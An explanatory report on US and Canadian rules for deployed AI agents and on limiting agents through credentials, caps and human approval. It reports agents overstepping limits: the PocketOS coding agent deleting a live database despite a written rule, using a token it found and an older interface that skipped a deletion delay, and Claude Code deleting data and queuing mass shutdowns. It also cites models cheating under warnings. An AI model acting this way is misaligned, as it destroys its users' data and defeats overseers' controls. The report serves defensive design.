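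California also requires the kind of assessment that Colorado dropped. Since 1 January 2026, a covered business has had to complete a risk assessment before using ADMT for significant decisions. A business that was already using it for such decisions before that date has until 31 December 2027. In the assessment, the business must weigh the benefits of the processing against the risks to people's privacy and describe the safeguards. It must review the assessment at least every three years and update it within 45 days of a material change. Starting in April 2028, it must also send summary information to the state's privacy agency. The employer could reuse most of the impact assessment for its recruitment agent, but would have to add the privacy risks.

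### When a human reviewer takes an agent out of scope

California's rules cover automated decision-making technology (ADMT) only if it replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making. A system falls outside the rules if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses the output along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado's law applies if the agent's output affected the decision, even if a person made the final decision. The technology trade group CCIA (2026) called this a "significantly lower threshold" than California's.

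| How the employer uses the agent | California | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| The agent ranks applicants and rejects them alone | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter approves each rejection without reading the application | Covered | Covered |
| A recruiter who understands the ranking reads every application and can overrule the agent | Not covered | Probably covered, unless records show that the ranking did not affect the result |
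| The agent only puts CVs into a standard layout, and a recruiter ranks them | Not covered | Not covered |

The California test applies to each decision, so if a recruiter carefully reads only the top 50 applications, only those 50 decisions fall outside its scope.

California's test gives employers an incentive to give recruiters time and authority, but also to overstate how much recruiters do. Colorado's test is harder to avoid, but an employer benefits less from having excellent reviewers under it. An employer that recruits in both states would do best to use Colorado's test to decide whom to notify, and to keep its reviewers anyway because they catch mistakes.

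### Texas, Illinois and New York City

Three other laws already apply to the recruitment agent. Texas's AI act, in force since 1 January 2026, bans a few uses, including developing or deploying AI with the intent to discriminate unlawfully. A difference in results between groups does not by itself prove intent. The act allows fines of up to $200,000 for a violation that the organisation cannot cure, but an employer whose agent accidentally rejects too many disabled applicants would probably not owe one.

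It could be liable in Illinois, where an amendment to the Human Rights Act took effect on the same day. The amendment bans employers from using AI that has the *effect* of discriminating in recruitment, promotion or dismissal, and from using postcodes as a stand-in for protected characteristics such as race. Employers must also give notice that they use AI for these purposes. Applicants can file a complaint with the state and later sue, so an Illinois employer is more exposed to claims from applicants than a Colorado employer is under SB 26-189.

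New York City has enforced its law on hiring tools since July 2023. An employer must get an independent audit of the tool within the year before using it, publish a summary, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days in advance. The audit compares results by sex, race and ethnicity, so it would not reveal a problem with disability or age. The rules cover only tools that outweigh or replace human judgement. Enforcement has been weak. In December 2025 the state comptroller reported that the city had found one case of non-compliance among 32 companies, while state auditors reviewing the same companies had found at least 17 potential cases.

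California's SB 53, one of the best-known state AI laws, requires developers of the most powerful models, those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, to publish safety information and report serious incidents. It does not bind ordinary deployers, so the software company, which rents its model, has no duties under it.

### Why the refund and coding agents mostly fall outside

The refund agent makes thousands of decisions about people, but refunds aren't among the areas that Colorado and California list, such as employment and housing. If the shop let the agent decide who may pay in instalments, the agent would be making lending decisions, and both states' rules could apply. Colorado's new chatbot law probably doesn't cover an agent that only handles refunds because, according to the law firm Seyfarth, it targets general-purpose conversational services.

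These laws are even less likely to cover the coding agent because it usually makes no decisions about individuals. The PocketOS deletion disrupted car rental firms and their customers for more than a day, but it denied no one a job or a loan, so Colorado's law would not have entitled any of them to a notice, an explanation or a review. An organisation that ranked its agents only by the duties these laws impose would put the coding agent near the bottom, even though that agent could cause its largest loss.

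The laws have this gap because legislators wrote them to address unfair scoring, before agents that could delete a database were common. Under other state law, customers can still sue over such damage for breach of contract or negligence, and every state requires notice of certain data breaches. California's AB 316 stops a defendant from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously.

### Can Washington override the states?

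Congress can override state laws on AI because the Constitution makes valid federal law supreme and lets Congress regulate interstate commerce. But in *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018), the Supreme Court held that Congress cannot order states not to legislate, and that a federal law must regulate private parties to displace state law. Congress could set national duties for employers that use AI, or give companies a right to be free of certain state rules. A law that only barred states from regulating AI would be easier to challenge.

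The president has much less power than Congress to override state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order that told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify burdensome ones. It also threatened some states' broadband funding and called for a proposal to Congress. The order did not suspend any state law. In July 2026 another federal proposal cited Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination, which the state had already repealed (Sequeira 2026, *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology*).

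Congress has not agreed to override state AI laws. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. Supporters of a federal standard tried again in 2026 with the draft Great American AI Act in June and a Senate draft in September, but neither has become law. The Congress elected in November begins its term on 3 January 2027, two days after the Colorado and California rules start to apply. Supporters will have to reintroduce any bill that the current Congress has not passed by then.

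The main argument for overriding state laws is the cost of complying with many different ones. A supplier sells the same recruitment agent in every state, but a procedure that exempts it from California's rules may not exempt it from Colorado's. Large companies can more easily afford lawyers to track these differences than small ones can. Supporters also argue that one state's strict rules can shape products for the whole country, and that differing state laws slow American companies competing with Chinese ones.

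Opponents respond that Congress has not passed anything to replace the state laws. If it overrode them now, a rejected applicant in Denver would lose the right to an explanation. States can also correct their mistakes quickly, as Colorado did when it rewrote its law before its requirements took effect.

The case for a single national rule is strongest for the training of powerful models, which developers cannot easily vary by state. It is weaker for hiring and housing decisions, which states have long regulated and where an employer can already adapt its notices and procedures to each state. Much of the cost of complying with different state laws comes from their differing definitions, and Congress could reduce it by setting common definitions and a minimum level of protection. Deployers should check whether any future bill overrides only laws on developing AI or also laws on using it, and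 whether it preserves general discrimination and consumer law.

State law fully binds deployers until Congress acts or a court intervenes. An employer using the recruitment agent must already follow the Texas, Illinois and New York City laws when it recruits in those places, and may have to complete a risk assessment under California's rules. It has less than a month to prepare its notices, explanations and reviewers for Colorado and California. Most of that work would still be useful if Congress later overrode the state laws, because the employer would need to know why its agent rejected someone in order to defend itself against a federal discrimination claim.

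## What Canadian law requires

Canada has no general AI statute. In June 2022 the government proposed one, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, as part of Bill C-27, which also contained a new privacy law. The act would have required risk assessments, measures against bias and public reporting for "high-impact" AI systems (WeirFoulds, *Bill C-36 and the Future of Canada's Federal Private Sector Privacy Law*). A parliamentary committee was still reviewing the bill clause by clause when the session ended on 6 January 2025, and the bill lapsed (Mondaq, *Federal Privacy Reform*, 2025).

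The government has since dropped the AI half and kept the privacy half. Fasken's *Bill C-36* (2026) reports that the AI act had drawn wide criticism and delayed the whole package. The national strategy of 4 June 2026, *AI for All*, called for a modern privacy law and did not mention AI legislation. Eleven days later the minister for AI introduced Bill C-36, which deals only with privacy.

The duties of an organisation that deploys an agent in Canada therefore come from privacy, employment, human rights and financial rules. Some of these rules are federal and some provincial, and those that apply to the recruitment agent can differ considerably depending on the employer.

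### What PIPEDA requires now

The Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA) is the federal privacy law for business. It dates from 2000 and does not mention AI, but it applies whenever a company handles personal information in the course of commercial activity. Quebec, Alberta and British Columbia have their own laws, which largely replace it for business within those provinces. Four of PIPEDA's requirements matter most for the refund agent.

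**Accountability.** The shop must name someone responsible for compliance. It also stays responsible for personal information it passes to a supplier for processing, and must use a contract or other means to secure comparable protection. If the supplier's agent emails one customer's address to another, the customer whose address was disclosed can complain about the shop. The shop can also be responsible for what an agent tells customers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a tribunal held the airline liable for incorrect information that its website chatbot gave a customer.

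**Appropriate purpose.** A company may use personal information only for purposes that a reasonable person would consider appropriate in the circumstances. Consent does not remove this limit. The shop could not use the refund agent to identify customers who are too ill or anxious to argue, even if its terms of service mentioned "personalised claims handling".

Consent is valid only if it is reasonable to expect people to understand what they are agreeing to and the possible consequences. A customer who sends a photograph of a broken kettle implicitly agrees that the shop may use it to judge the claim. This consent does not cover the supplier training a model on the photograph, so the shop should either ask the customer or forbid the training in its contract with the supplier.

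**Safeguards.** PIPEDA requires companies to match their security to the sensitivity of the information. After a leak, a company would find it hard to defend having given an agent access to every customer's record when the agent needed only one order at a time. PIPEDA also requires companies to report serious breaches.

PIPEDA lets customers access and correct the information a company holds about them, but it gives them no specific right to an explanation of an automated decision. Enforcement is also weak. Blakes' *Third Time's the Charm* explains that the Privacy Commissioner acts largely as an ombudsman and cannot order a company to comply. A complainant who wants an order or damages has to go to the Federal Court after the Commissioner reports.

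PIPEDA also leaves out most job applicants, because it covers them only if the employer is in a federally regulated industry, such as banking, airlines or telecommunications. If a manufacturer in Ontario runs the recruitment agent on 5,000 CVs, PIPEDA does not apply to its handling of them, and Ontario has no general privacy law for private employers.

### Quebec's rule on automated decisions

Quebec has the strictest rules in Canada on decisions by software. Section 12.1 of its private-sector privacy act, which the province added through a reform known as Law 25, has applied since September 2023. It covers any decision that a business bases *exclusively* on automated processing of personal information. Suppose a Montreal resident applies to the employer, and the agent ranks the application and rejects it:

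1. **Before launch.** The employer must carry out a privacy impact assessment of any project to acquire, develop or overhaul a system that handles personal information. The depth depends on how sensitive the information is, how much there is and what it is for. The employer needs a further assessment before it sends CVs outside Quebec. A server in Toronto counts as outside Quebec, and so does an American company's model.
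2. **With the rejection.** The employer must tell the applicant that the decision was exclusively automated, at the latest when it communicates the decision.
3. **On request.** The employer must disclose the personal information it used, the reasons for the decision, and the main factors and parameters behind it. It must also tell the applicant about the right to have that information corrected.
4. **Review.** The applicant must have a chance to put their case to a member of staff who is in a position to review the decision.

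The employer can easily include the second step in a rejection email. The third relies on the same fixed criteria and scoring records the employer needs for explanations under EU law. The fourth requires someone with the authority to put an application back into the process. Quebec's privacy regulator can impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, for breaches that include failing to comply with section 12.1. The most serious offences carry fines of up to C$25 million or 4% of turnover.

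The word "exclusively" limits the rule considerably. If a recruiter reads the application and decides, section 12.1 does not apply, even if the agent's ranking influenced the result. Colorado's law would probably still cover that decision. Section 12.1 does not say how much a person must do to take a decision outside the rule. A recruiter who approves 400 rejections in a minute has arguably not made those decisions, and an employer would be unwise to rely on such approvals to avoid the rule.

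In another respect, the Quebec rule is wider than its European and American counterparts, because it covers decisions of any importance. The EU's rule on automated decisions requires a legal or similarly significant effect, and Colorado's law lists the kinds of decision it covers. Section 12.1 has neither limit, so it applies to the refund agent. If 800 of the shop's 10,000 monthly requests come from Quebec and the agent settles nearly all of them alone, the shop needs a notice in nearly 800 emails a month, including those that grant the refund, though one standard sentence would be enough. The shop also needs a clerk who can answer customers who object, and its register already provides for this.

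### Ontario's job-posting rule and human rights law

Since 1 January 2026, Ontario's Employment Standards Act has required employers with at least 25 employees to disclose in public job postings any use of AI to screen, assess or select applicants. The rule's definition of AI closely follows the one in the EU's AI Act, so it covers the recruitment agent.

The employer could comply with one sentence, such as "We use AI to screen and rank applications." The rule does not require it to name the product, explain a rejection or offer a review. The rule applies even when a recruiter makes every final decision, because using AI to assess applicants is enough. An employer will break the rule if it does not know that its recruitment software has gained an AI ranking feature, which is a practical reason to keep the register up to date.

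Federally regulated employers fall outside Ontario's employment standards, so a bank in Toronto does not have to include the sentence. The main differences for a private employer look like this:

| Employer | Privacy law covering applicants | Specific rule on AI or automated decisions |
|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer in Quebec | Quebec's private-sector act | Notice, explanation and review if the agent decides alone |
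| Manufacturer in Ontario | No general statute | Statement in the job posting |
| Manufacturer in Alberta or British Columbia | The province's own privacy act | None comparable to Quebec's section 12.1 |
| Bank or airline | PIPEDA; in Quebec, provincial law may apply too | None under PIPEDA |

Human rights law applies to all of these employers. It bans discrimination in hiring, whether or not it is intended, and requires employers to accommodate disabled people up to the point of undue hardship. An agent that marks applicants down for employment gaps caused by illness can therefore put any of these employers in breach, whatever their job postings disclose. Human rights law protects Ontario applicants much more than the disclosure in a posting does, although the disclosure may alert them to the problem.

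### What Bill C-36 would change

Bill C-36 would replace PIPEDA's privacy rules with a new Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act. Several of its provisions would affect agents.

The bill defines an automated decision system as "any technology that assists or replaces the judgment of human decision-makers" through listed techniques. Canadian HR Reporter's *The most significant change to Canada's private sector privacy legislation* quotes the list in full. It runs from rules-based systems to neural networks and ends with "other technique", so the bill would cover both the refund agent and the fixed script that refunds every parcel marked as lost. An organisation could not escape the definition by arguing that its product is not AI or not an agent.

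**The right to an explanation.** The right would apply to decisions, predictions and recommendations that could have a legal or similarly significant effect on someone. Fasken notes that this threshold mirrors the GDPR's. On request, the organisation would have to explain the output, stating what kind of personal information was used, where it came from and which factors mattered most. The person could also make written representations to an employee able to review the decision. DLA Piper (2026) adds that organisations would have to disclose their use of systems that produce these outputs, as they would have under Bill C-27.

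A recommendation is enough to trigger the duty, so keeping a recruiter in the process would not remove it, although it does in Quebec. But the threshold is higher than both Quebec's and the "significant impact" that Bill C-27 would have required. A refused loan would meet it, but a refused €64 refund might not.

**Inferred information.** Personal information would expressly include what an organisation infers about someone. If the refund agent wrote "probably dishonest" in a customer's notes, that note would be personal information. The rules on access and correction would cover it unless an exception applied.

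**Transfers abroad.** Before sending personal information outside Canada, an organisation would have to carry out a privacy impact assessment and take measures to reduce the risks it finds. Nearly every agent built on an American company's model is likely to send personal information abroad at some point.

Service providers would have direct duties on security and breach reporting. Miller Thomson points out that a service provider using the information for its own purposes would become fully subject to the act for that use.

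**Influencing people.** The bill would let companies use personal information without consent for certain business activities, or where they have a legitimate interest that outweighs the harm. Neither exception would apply if the purpose is to influence someone's behaviour or decisions. The law firm Gowling WLG concludes in its *Bill C-36 Timeline of Developments* (2026) that this effectively signals a need for express consent to uses such as personalised pricing. The restriction would affect a pricing agent that looks up a customer's past purchases before quoting a price, but not one that uses only costs and competitors' prices.

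Like PIPEDA, the new act would cover personal information from commercial activities, but it would cover employment information only in federally regulated businesses. Hicks Morley's *Canada Tables Bill C-36, the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) notes that the two laws are similar in scope. A bank would have to explain why its agent rejected a job applicant, but the Ontario manufacturer would not. The right to an explanation, the bill's most useful, would therefore not apply to most recruitment agents.

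### The new regulator and its penalties

Bill C-36 would move oversight of private-sector privacy from the Privacy Commissioner to a new Digital Safety and Data Protection Commission with five full-time members. One member, the Privacy and Consumer Data Commissioner, would investigate complaints and issue a notice of contravention, with any proposed penalty. The organisation or the complainant could ask the Commission to review the notice, and then appeal to the Federal Court.

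Penalties could reach C$10 million or 3% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. For an employer with revenue of C$2 billion, the maximum would be C$60 million. The most serious offences, such as knowingly defying an order, would carry fines of up to C$25 million or 5% of worldwide revenue. People could also sue for damages once the regulator or a court had found a breach. The regulator would have to consider factors such as the organisation's size and the importance of innovation when it used its powers, so a small firm that made an honest mistake would probably pay far less than the maximum.

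### When the bill might apply

The bill is still far from applying to anyone. In late August, Parliament's record of *An Act to enact the Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* (2026) listed it at second reading, with no debate yet held. In September, Rijo (2026), in *Canada's Bill C-36 sets $10 million privacy fines as Parliament returns*, expected Parliament to decide on the bill in the autumn session. It does not appear to have become law by early December.

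Bill C-36 cannot take effect unless Bill C-34 passes. C-34 covers online harms and AI chatbots, and would create the new regulator. On 2 December the Privacy Commissioner was still discussing how C-34 could coexist with a Senate bill on pornography (Collins, 2026, *Privacy commissioner offers support for C-34 coexisting with Senate pornography bill*).

In *New Rights, New Powers, Long Delays*, Geist (2026) counts seven steps between the bill and a working law, and expects no substantive change for Canadians until 2030 or later. After C-34 passes, the cabinet has to establish the Commission, appoint its members and fund it. The Commission then has to write its own rules and prepare for its work on online harms. Geist doesn't expect the cabinet to bring in the privacy law, appoint someone to enforce it or write the remaining regulations until the Commission has done this.

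Officials expect the Commission to take 12 to 18 months to set up, with PIPEDA and the Privacy Commissioner staying in place meanwhile, according to BetaKit's *With update to Canada’s privacy laws, feds are building a “super-regulator”*. They have given no estimate for the rest of the timeline, so Geist's date is a forecast by a critic of the bill. He says C-36 requires only that the Commission exist before the privacy provisions start, not that it have finished its other work, so the government could move faster. But two earlier attempts at the same reform died in Parliament, and an organisation would be rash to plan around an early date.

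### The dispute over Bill C-36

The government says the bill would give people more control over their data, and so more confidence in AI. Canadian Government Executive's *Ottawa moves to modernize privacy rules for the AI era* says it is also meant to give organisations clearer rules for responsible innovation. The Privacy Commissioner would lose some of his responsibilities under the bill, but he called it "a pivotal step for privacy in Canada" in his office's *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada on Bill C-36* (2026).

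Civil liberties groups are more critical. The Canadian Civil Liberties Association (CCLA) argues in *Proposed Bill C-36, Protecting Privacy and Consumer Data Act* that the bill erodes privacy rights and fails to deal meaningfully with well-documented harms from AI. It says many of the advertised benefits, including the ban on some kinds of surveillance pricing, restate what federal law has required for over 25 years. OpenMedia, a digital rights group, is campaigning to keep the Privacy Commissioner in charge, and Geist considers the change of regulator the bill's biggest mistake.

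The CCLA has a point about pricing, since PIPEDA's test of appropriate purpose could already catch the worst practices. But nobody can enforce that test by order, and a C$10 million penalty would make it stronger. The right to have a person review a decision would also be new in federal private-sector law. The objection to the regulator seems stronger. The present Commissioner answers to Parliament, whereas the new Commission would have members appointed by the cabinet and would report through a minister. The government could have given the existing Commissioner the same powers, and the right to an explanation could then have taken effect years earlier.

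### OSFI Guideline E-23

The Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI), which supervises Canada's banks and federally regulated insurers, published the final version of Guideline E-23 on model risk in September 2025. It takes effect on 1 May 2027. The earlier version covered only deposit-taking institutions, such as banks. The guideline is not a statute, but OSFI checks whether institutions follow it and can increase supervision of those that don't.

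E-23 defines a model as an application of theoretical, empirical or judgemental assumptions or statistical techniques, expressly including AI and machine learning, that processes input data to generate results. A model has an input component, a processing component that identifies relationships between the inputs, and a component that presents the results in a form the business can use. For the bank's payment agent, the guideline's main expectations might work out like this:

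| Expectation | What it involves | The payment agent |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory | An up-to-date record of models, with their owners, uses, limits and dependencies | One entry for the agent, naming the language model, its version and every connected tool |
| Risk rating | A rating based on factors such as purpose, complexity, autonomy, data quality and effects on customers | High, because the agent moves customers' money with little human involvement |
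| Validation | Review by people independent of the developers, before use and after significant changes | A separate team tests complete payments, including unclear and hostile instructions |
| Monitoring | Continuing checks against set limits, with a plan for when the model breaches them | Staff compare payments with customers' instructions, and suspend the agent if errors exceed the limit |
| Third-party models | The same standards as for models built in-house | The supplier's contract provides test results and notice before the language model changes |

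The amount of work depends on the risk. An agent that summarises internal meetings would need a brief entry and a light review. Small institutions are covered too, but OSFI expects simpler arrangements from them than from large banks.

### Is an agent a "model"?

The definition does not mention agents, so a bank has to decide how it applies to them. The language model inside the payment agent clearly fits, because it takes in text, processes it with statistical techniques and produces output that the bank uses. The rest of the agent fits less well, because the scaffolding, the access keys and the payment connection are ordinary software. Tool calls also differ from the estimates that conventional models produce.

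A bank could therefore list only the language model and leave the rest to its technology department, but it makes more sense to treat the whole agent as one model. Suppose the payment system times out after accepting a $640 payment, and the agent tries again and pays twice. The language model read the payee and the amount correctly both times, so validating it alone would miss the fault, which is in how the agent handles an unanswered call. OSFI also includes autonomy among its rating factors, which suggests that it cares about what a system does as well as what it calculates.

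Agents will still be hard to validate, because validators cannot rebuild a rented language model and the supplier may replace it before they finish testing. With a credit model, validators can usually rebuild the model or compare its forecasts with what borrowers later did. E-23 leaves the bank to find methods that suit the model. For an agent, this mostly means running many complete tasks and repeating the tests whenever the model, instructions or tools change.

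American regulators, by contrast, excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2. A bank that runs the same payment agent in Toronto and New York will have to apply E-23 to at least its language model from May 2027, while under the American guidance the bank chooses its own controls. The Canadian approach gives banks a clearer starting point, but it extends procedures that supervisors first wrote for much simpler systems. A bank operating in both countries would do best to build one programme to the Canadian standard, since it could use the same records to answer most of an American examiner's likely questions.

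E-23 may not cover the bank's access keys or its contract with the agent's supplier, but OSFI's existing guidelines on technology and cyber risk (B-13) and third-party risk (B-10) already do. The bank should not wait until E-23 takes effect in May 2027 to limit the payments its agent can make.

### Public bodies and the federal directive

Federal departments have had rules on automated decisions for longer than anyone else in Canada. The Treasury Board's Directive on Automated Decision-Making took effect in 2019 and applies to systems that make or support administrative decisions, such as whether someone gets a benefit or a permit. Since 2023, it has also applied to internal services such as hiring. Its definition covers technology that assists or replaces human judgement, and Bill C-36 now uses nearly the same wording.

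Before launching a system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that scores the system's risks and the measures to reduce them. The department must publish the result, which places the system at one of four levels, from little or no impact (I) to very high and irreversible impact (IV). Duties such as notice, explanation, testing for bias and outside review increase with the level. At levels III and IV, a person must make the final decision.

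If a department earns at least 80% of the available points for its safeguards, the tool takes 15% off the raw risk score. Level III begins just above 50%, so a system with a raw score of 56% can drop to level II, where it is allowed to decide without a person. This is a weakness in the scoring, because a department might lose the human decision-maker by documenting its other safeguards well. A department that used the recruitment agent would do better to keep a recruiter in charge of rejections whatever the score.

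The Treasury Board amended the directive in June 2025 and gave departments a year to make older systems comply. The directive does not bind private companies, but a supplier that sells an agent to a department will still be affected, because the department needs information about how the agent works to complete the assessment.

### Guidance on agents

The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security is one of the agencies that issued the May 2026 guidance on agentic AI. The guidance creates no new legal duties, but ignoring it could still count against an organisation. PIPEDA requires appropriate safeguards, and published advice from the government's own experts is an obvious standard for judging them.

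Canada's privacy commissioners issued joint principles on generative AI in December 2023. The principles predate current agents, but they apply the ordinary requirements on legal authority, appropriate purpose and accountability to the technology that agents use.

The provincial securities regulators' joint body published Staff Notice 11-348 in December 2024 and took comments until March 2025. Like FINRA, the regulators treat existing rules as applying whatever technology a firm uses. They doubted that an AI system could yet replace the person who makes investment decisions for clients and reliably meet the duty to ensure that each investment suits the client. Models have improved greatly since then, but the duty has not changed, and a firm that let an agent manage portfolios alone would have to show that the agent meets it.

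| Status in December 2026 | Rule | Whom it binds | Main effect on agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binds now | PIPEDA | Businesses in commercial activity, except where a similar provincial law applies; federally regulated employers | Accountability for suppliers, appropriate purpose, consent, safeguards |
| Binds now | Quebec's private-sector privacy act | Businesses operating in Quebec | Impact assessments; notice, explanation and review when an agent decides alone |
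| Binds now | Ontario's job-posting rule | Provincially regulated employers with at least 25 employees | A statement that AI screens, assesses or selects applicants |
| Binds now | Human rights statutes | All employers and service providers | No discrimination, including by effect |
| Binds now | Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Published impact assessment; human final decision at levels III and IV |
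| Scheduled for 1 May 2027 | OSFI Guideline E-23 (supervisory guideline) | Federally regulated financial institutions | Inventory, risk rating, independent validation and monitoring |
| Proposed | Bill C-36 | Much the same organisations as PIPEDA | Explanation and human review of significant decisions; penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of revenue, and higher fines for serious offences |
| Proposed | Bill C-34 | Social media and AI chatbot services | Safety duties; creates the regulator on which C-36 depends |

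## Limiting what an agent may do and placing human approval

Laws in Europe, Canada and some American states entitle people to have a person review certain automated decisions. It is tempting to extend the idea and have someone approve everything an agent does. But people who approve hundreds of requests a day tend to stop reading them, so approval should be the last control an organisation adds:

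1. Remove every tool the agent does not need.
2. Give the agent its own identity, with credentials that expire quickly.
3. Separate test systems from live ones.
4. Cap the size, number and speed of the agent's actions.
5. Make its actions reversible where possible.
6. Add approval steps for the dangerous actions that remain.

Early steps save work later because the shop does not have to limit the use of tools the agent lacks, and a clerk rarely needs to approve actions the shop can easily undo.

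### Why a written instruction is weaker than an enforced limit

The quickest way to restrict an agent is to add a rule to its instructions, such as "never delete live data". This makes a deletion less likely but cannot rule it out. A limit in the payment system or cloud account is more reliable, because ordinary software checks each tool call against a fixed condition and rejects any call that breaks it, regardless of what text led the model to make the call.

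According to Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, PocketOS's coding agent deleted the company's live database while under a rule that forbade "destructive/irreversible git commands" unless the user asked for them. The rule did not literally cover the deletion, because git is a program that tracks versions of code and the agent deleted a cloud company's storage volume. An engineer would have understood that the rule was meant to prevent this kind of damage too. A longer list of forbidden commands would still have had gaps.

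Instructions are still worth writing, especially for things software can't check, such as whether an email is tactful. But in the tests by Kouremetis, models cheated 8.5% of the time even under the strictest warnings, and that failure rate would be too high for a payment limit.

Enforced limits can also fail if there is a way around them. Railway, which hosted the PocketOS data, told Chandler that it normally delayed deletions, but that the agent had used an older interface without the delay. Railway has since added the delay to that interface. An organisation should therefore test whether an agent can get around each limit by any route its credentials allow.

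### Tools, identities and credentials

Least privilege applies to how each tool is designed as well as to which tools an agent gets. A general payment tool accepts any amount and any account, while a refund tool takes only an order number and an amount. A tool this narrow is harder to design for the coding agent, which needs a command line to do its job, so the software company instead has to restrict the workspace where the commands run.

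Each agent also needs its own account. If the recruitment agent used a recruiter's login, it could open everything the recruiter can, perhaps including salary files, and the records would not show whether the agent or the recruiter had rejected an applicant. When an agent works for a particular employee, the system should allow only actions that both the agent and the employee are permitted to take. Otherwise a junior employee could use the agent to read documents they are not allowed to see.

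Credentials should expire soon after the task. The shop's register allows 90 days between renewals of the payment key, so a thief could use a stolen key for up to three months. It would be safer to issue a new key for each claim, valid for ten minutes and one order. The scaffolding should hold the key so that it never enters the model's text, where a planted instruction could get the model to reveal it. With short-lived keys, however, refunds stop whenever the service that issues them breaks down.

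None of this helps if the agent can find a key meant for something else, as the PocketOS agent did. The coding agent should therefore run in an isolated workspace that contains no credentials except its own.

### Separation, caps and reversible actions

According to the AI Incident Database, PocketOS had a separate test environment, but the token worked across environments and Railway's interface did not check which one the agent was in. Test and live systems are properly separate only if they have different accounts and no credential works in both.

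Caps on quantity work best against harm that builds up through repetition. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the company's coding agent, Claude Code, once tried to stop software on about 2,000 of Anthropic's computing units and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs. An automated check caught the commands. A cap of ten units per command would have blocked the attempt to stop the software without requiring any judgement. The employer could also cap the number of rejections its agent sends in a day. Such caps are useless when a single action is enough to cause the harm, as it was at PocketOS.

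An organisation can make an action reversible by delaying it or by keeping a copy. The employer could hold rejection emails until the next working morning, and the software company could keep deleted data for seven days. A delay helps only if someone reviews the pending actions before they take effect.

In March, Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the online course provider DataTalks.Club, was using Claude Code when the agent deleted the live database while trying to remove duplicates it had created by mistake. Amazon's cloud service restored the data from a copy within 24 hours. To prevent a repeat, Grigorev added backups in more places, daily tests of restoring them, and settings that block deletion. Chandler notes that none of these measures changed the agent. Restore tests are easy to neglect, and PocketOS discovered that its latest usable snapshot was three months old.

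### The PocketOS failure as a table of controls

| Control | Would it have stopped the loss? | Where it sits | Cost in usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written rule against destructive commands | No, one was in place | Model's instructions | Almost none |
| Workspace with no keys except the agent's own | Yes, the agent would not have found the token | Agent's workspace | Engineers must supply keys for some tasks |
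| Token valid only for the test environment | Yes | Cloud company's permission system | Staff must manage more tokens |
| Token that expires within an hour | Probably, unless the agent found it within the hour | Credential system | Long jobs need renewals |
| Cap on the number of deletions | No, the agent needed only one | Cloud account or a gateway in front of it | Slower clean-up of old data |
| Delayed deletion | Yes, if someone noticed in time | Cloud company's interface | Storage costs, slower clean-up |
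| Backups in a separate account | No, but recovery would have been much faster | Second storage account | None for the agent; storage fees and restore tests |
| Approval before any deletion | Only if the approver recognised the live volume | Gateway between the agent and the cloud company | Work stops until someone answers |

PocketOS could not have applied all of these controls alone. Its founder, Jer Crane, says Railway's tokens carried blanket permissions, so a narrower token may not have been available. But PocketOS could have kept the token out of the agent's workspace and stored a backup elsewhere. Neither step would have made the agent noticeably less useful.

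### Where to put approval steps

The law firm Mayer Brown's *Governance of Agentic Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) suggests requiring human approval when an agent makes certain types of decision, such as those in health care or finance, when it could cause irreversible harm, and when it needs to go beyond its assigned work. An organisation can decide which actions need approval by asking whether it could undo each action in time, how large the action is, and how it would affect someone's job, money, health or rights.

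| Action | Can the organisation undo it? | Size | Effect on people | Placement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding agent runs tests in its workspace | Yes | Small | None | No approval |
| Coding agent releases code | Usually, by restoring the old version | Every customer | Possible outage | An engineer approves each release |
| Coding agent deletes live data | Perhaps not | Whole business | Severe | The agent has no access |
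| Recruitment agent schedules an interview | Yes | One person | Minor | No approval; staff check a sample |
| Recruitment agent rejects an applicant | Only until someone else gets the job | One person | Serious | A recruiter decides |
| Refund agent pays €640 | Rarely | Large for this shop | Minor | A clerk approves |
| Refund agent refuses €40 | Yes, if the customer objects | Small | Minor for most, but the customer bears it | A clerk reviews on request; staff check a sample |

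Serious effects on a person should outweigh small size, because a rule based only on money would let the agent send thousands of rejections.

The approver needs to see the exact action and the original evidence, such as the amount, the order and the customer's photograph, because the agent's summary may omit the problem. The approval should cover only that action, so that the agent cannot get approval for a €64 payment and then pay €640. If nobody answers, the action should wait rather than proceed automatically after a set time, such as an hour.

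Asking a person to approve a whole plan can also work better than asking them to approve each step. Anthropic found that users of Claude Code rejected 39% of the plans it presented, but only 3% of requests to run individual commands. This suggests that people read plans more carefully. It does not prove that they caught more errors, since some users may have rejected plans because they wanted a different design.

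### How much work approvals create

The shop's 10,000 monthly requests, with about six tool calls each, come to roughly 2,000 actions a day. If 5% need approval and each approval takes three minutes, approvals take 2,000 × 0.05 × 3 = 300 minutes a day, or five hours, which one clerk can manage.

At 20%, the clerk would have 400 requests to review, which would take 20 hours. The shop would need four people, each reviewing for five hours. If it kept only one person reviewing for five hours, each request would get 45 seconds.

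The review workload can grow without anyone deciding to increase it. If refund requests triple after Christmas, the 5% share alone takes 15 hours a day to review. The shop should decide in advance whether to bring in more reviewers or let claims wait, because otherwise the clerk will probably save time by checking less.

### Do reviewers catch errors?

Anthropic tested whether people would refuse a dangerous command when asked to approve it. In a controlled experiment, 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one request for permission showed a clearly dangerous command instead of the real one. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automated check, which Anthropic calls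 auto mode, blocked 89% of the same commands.

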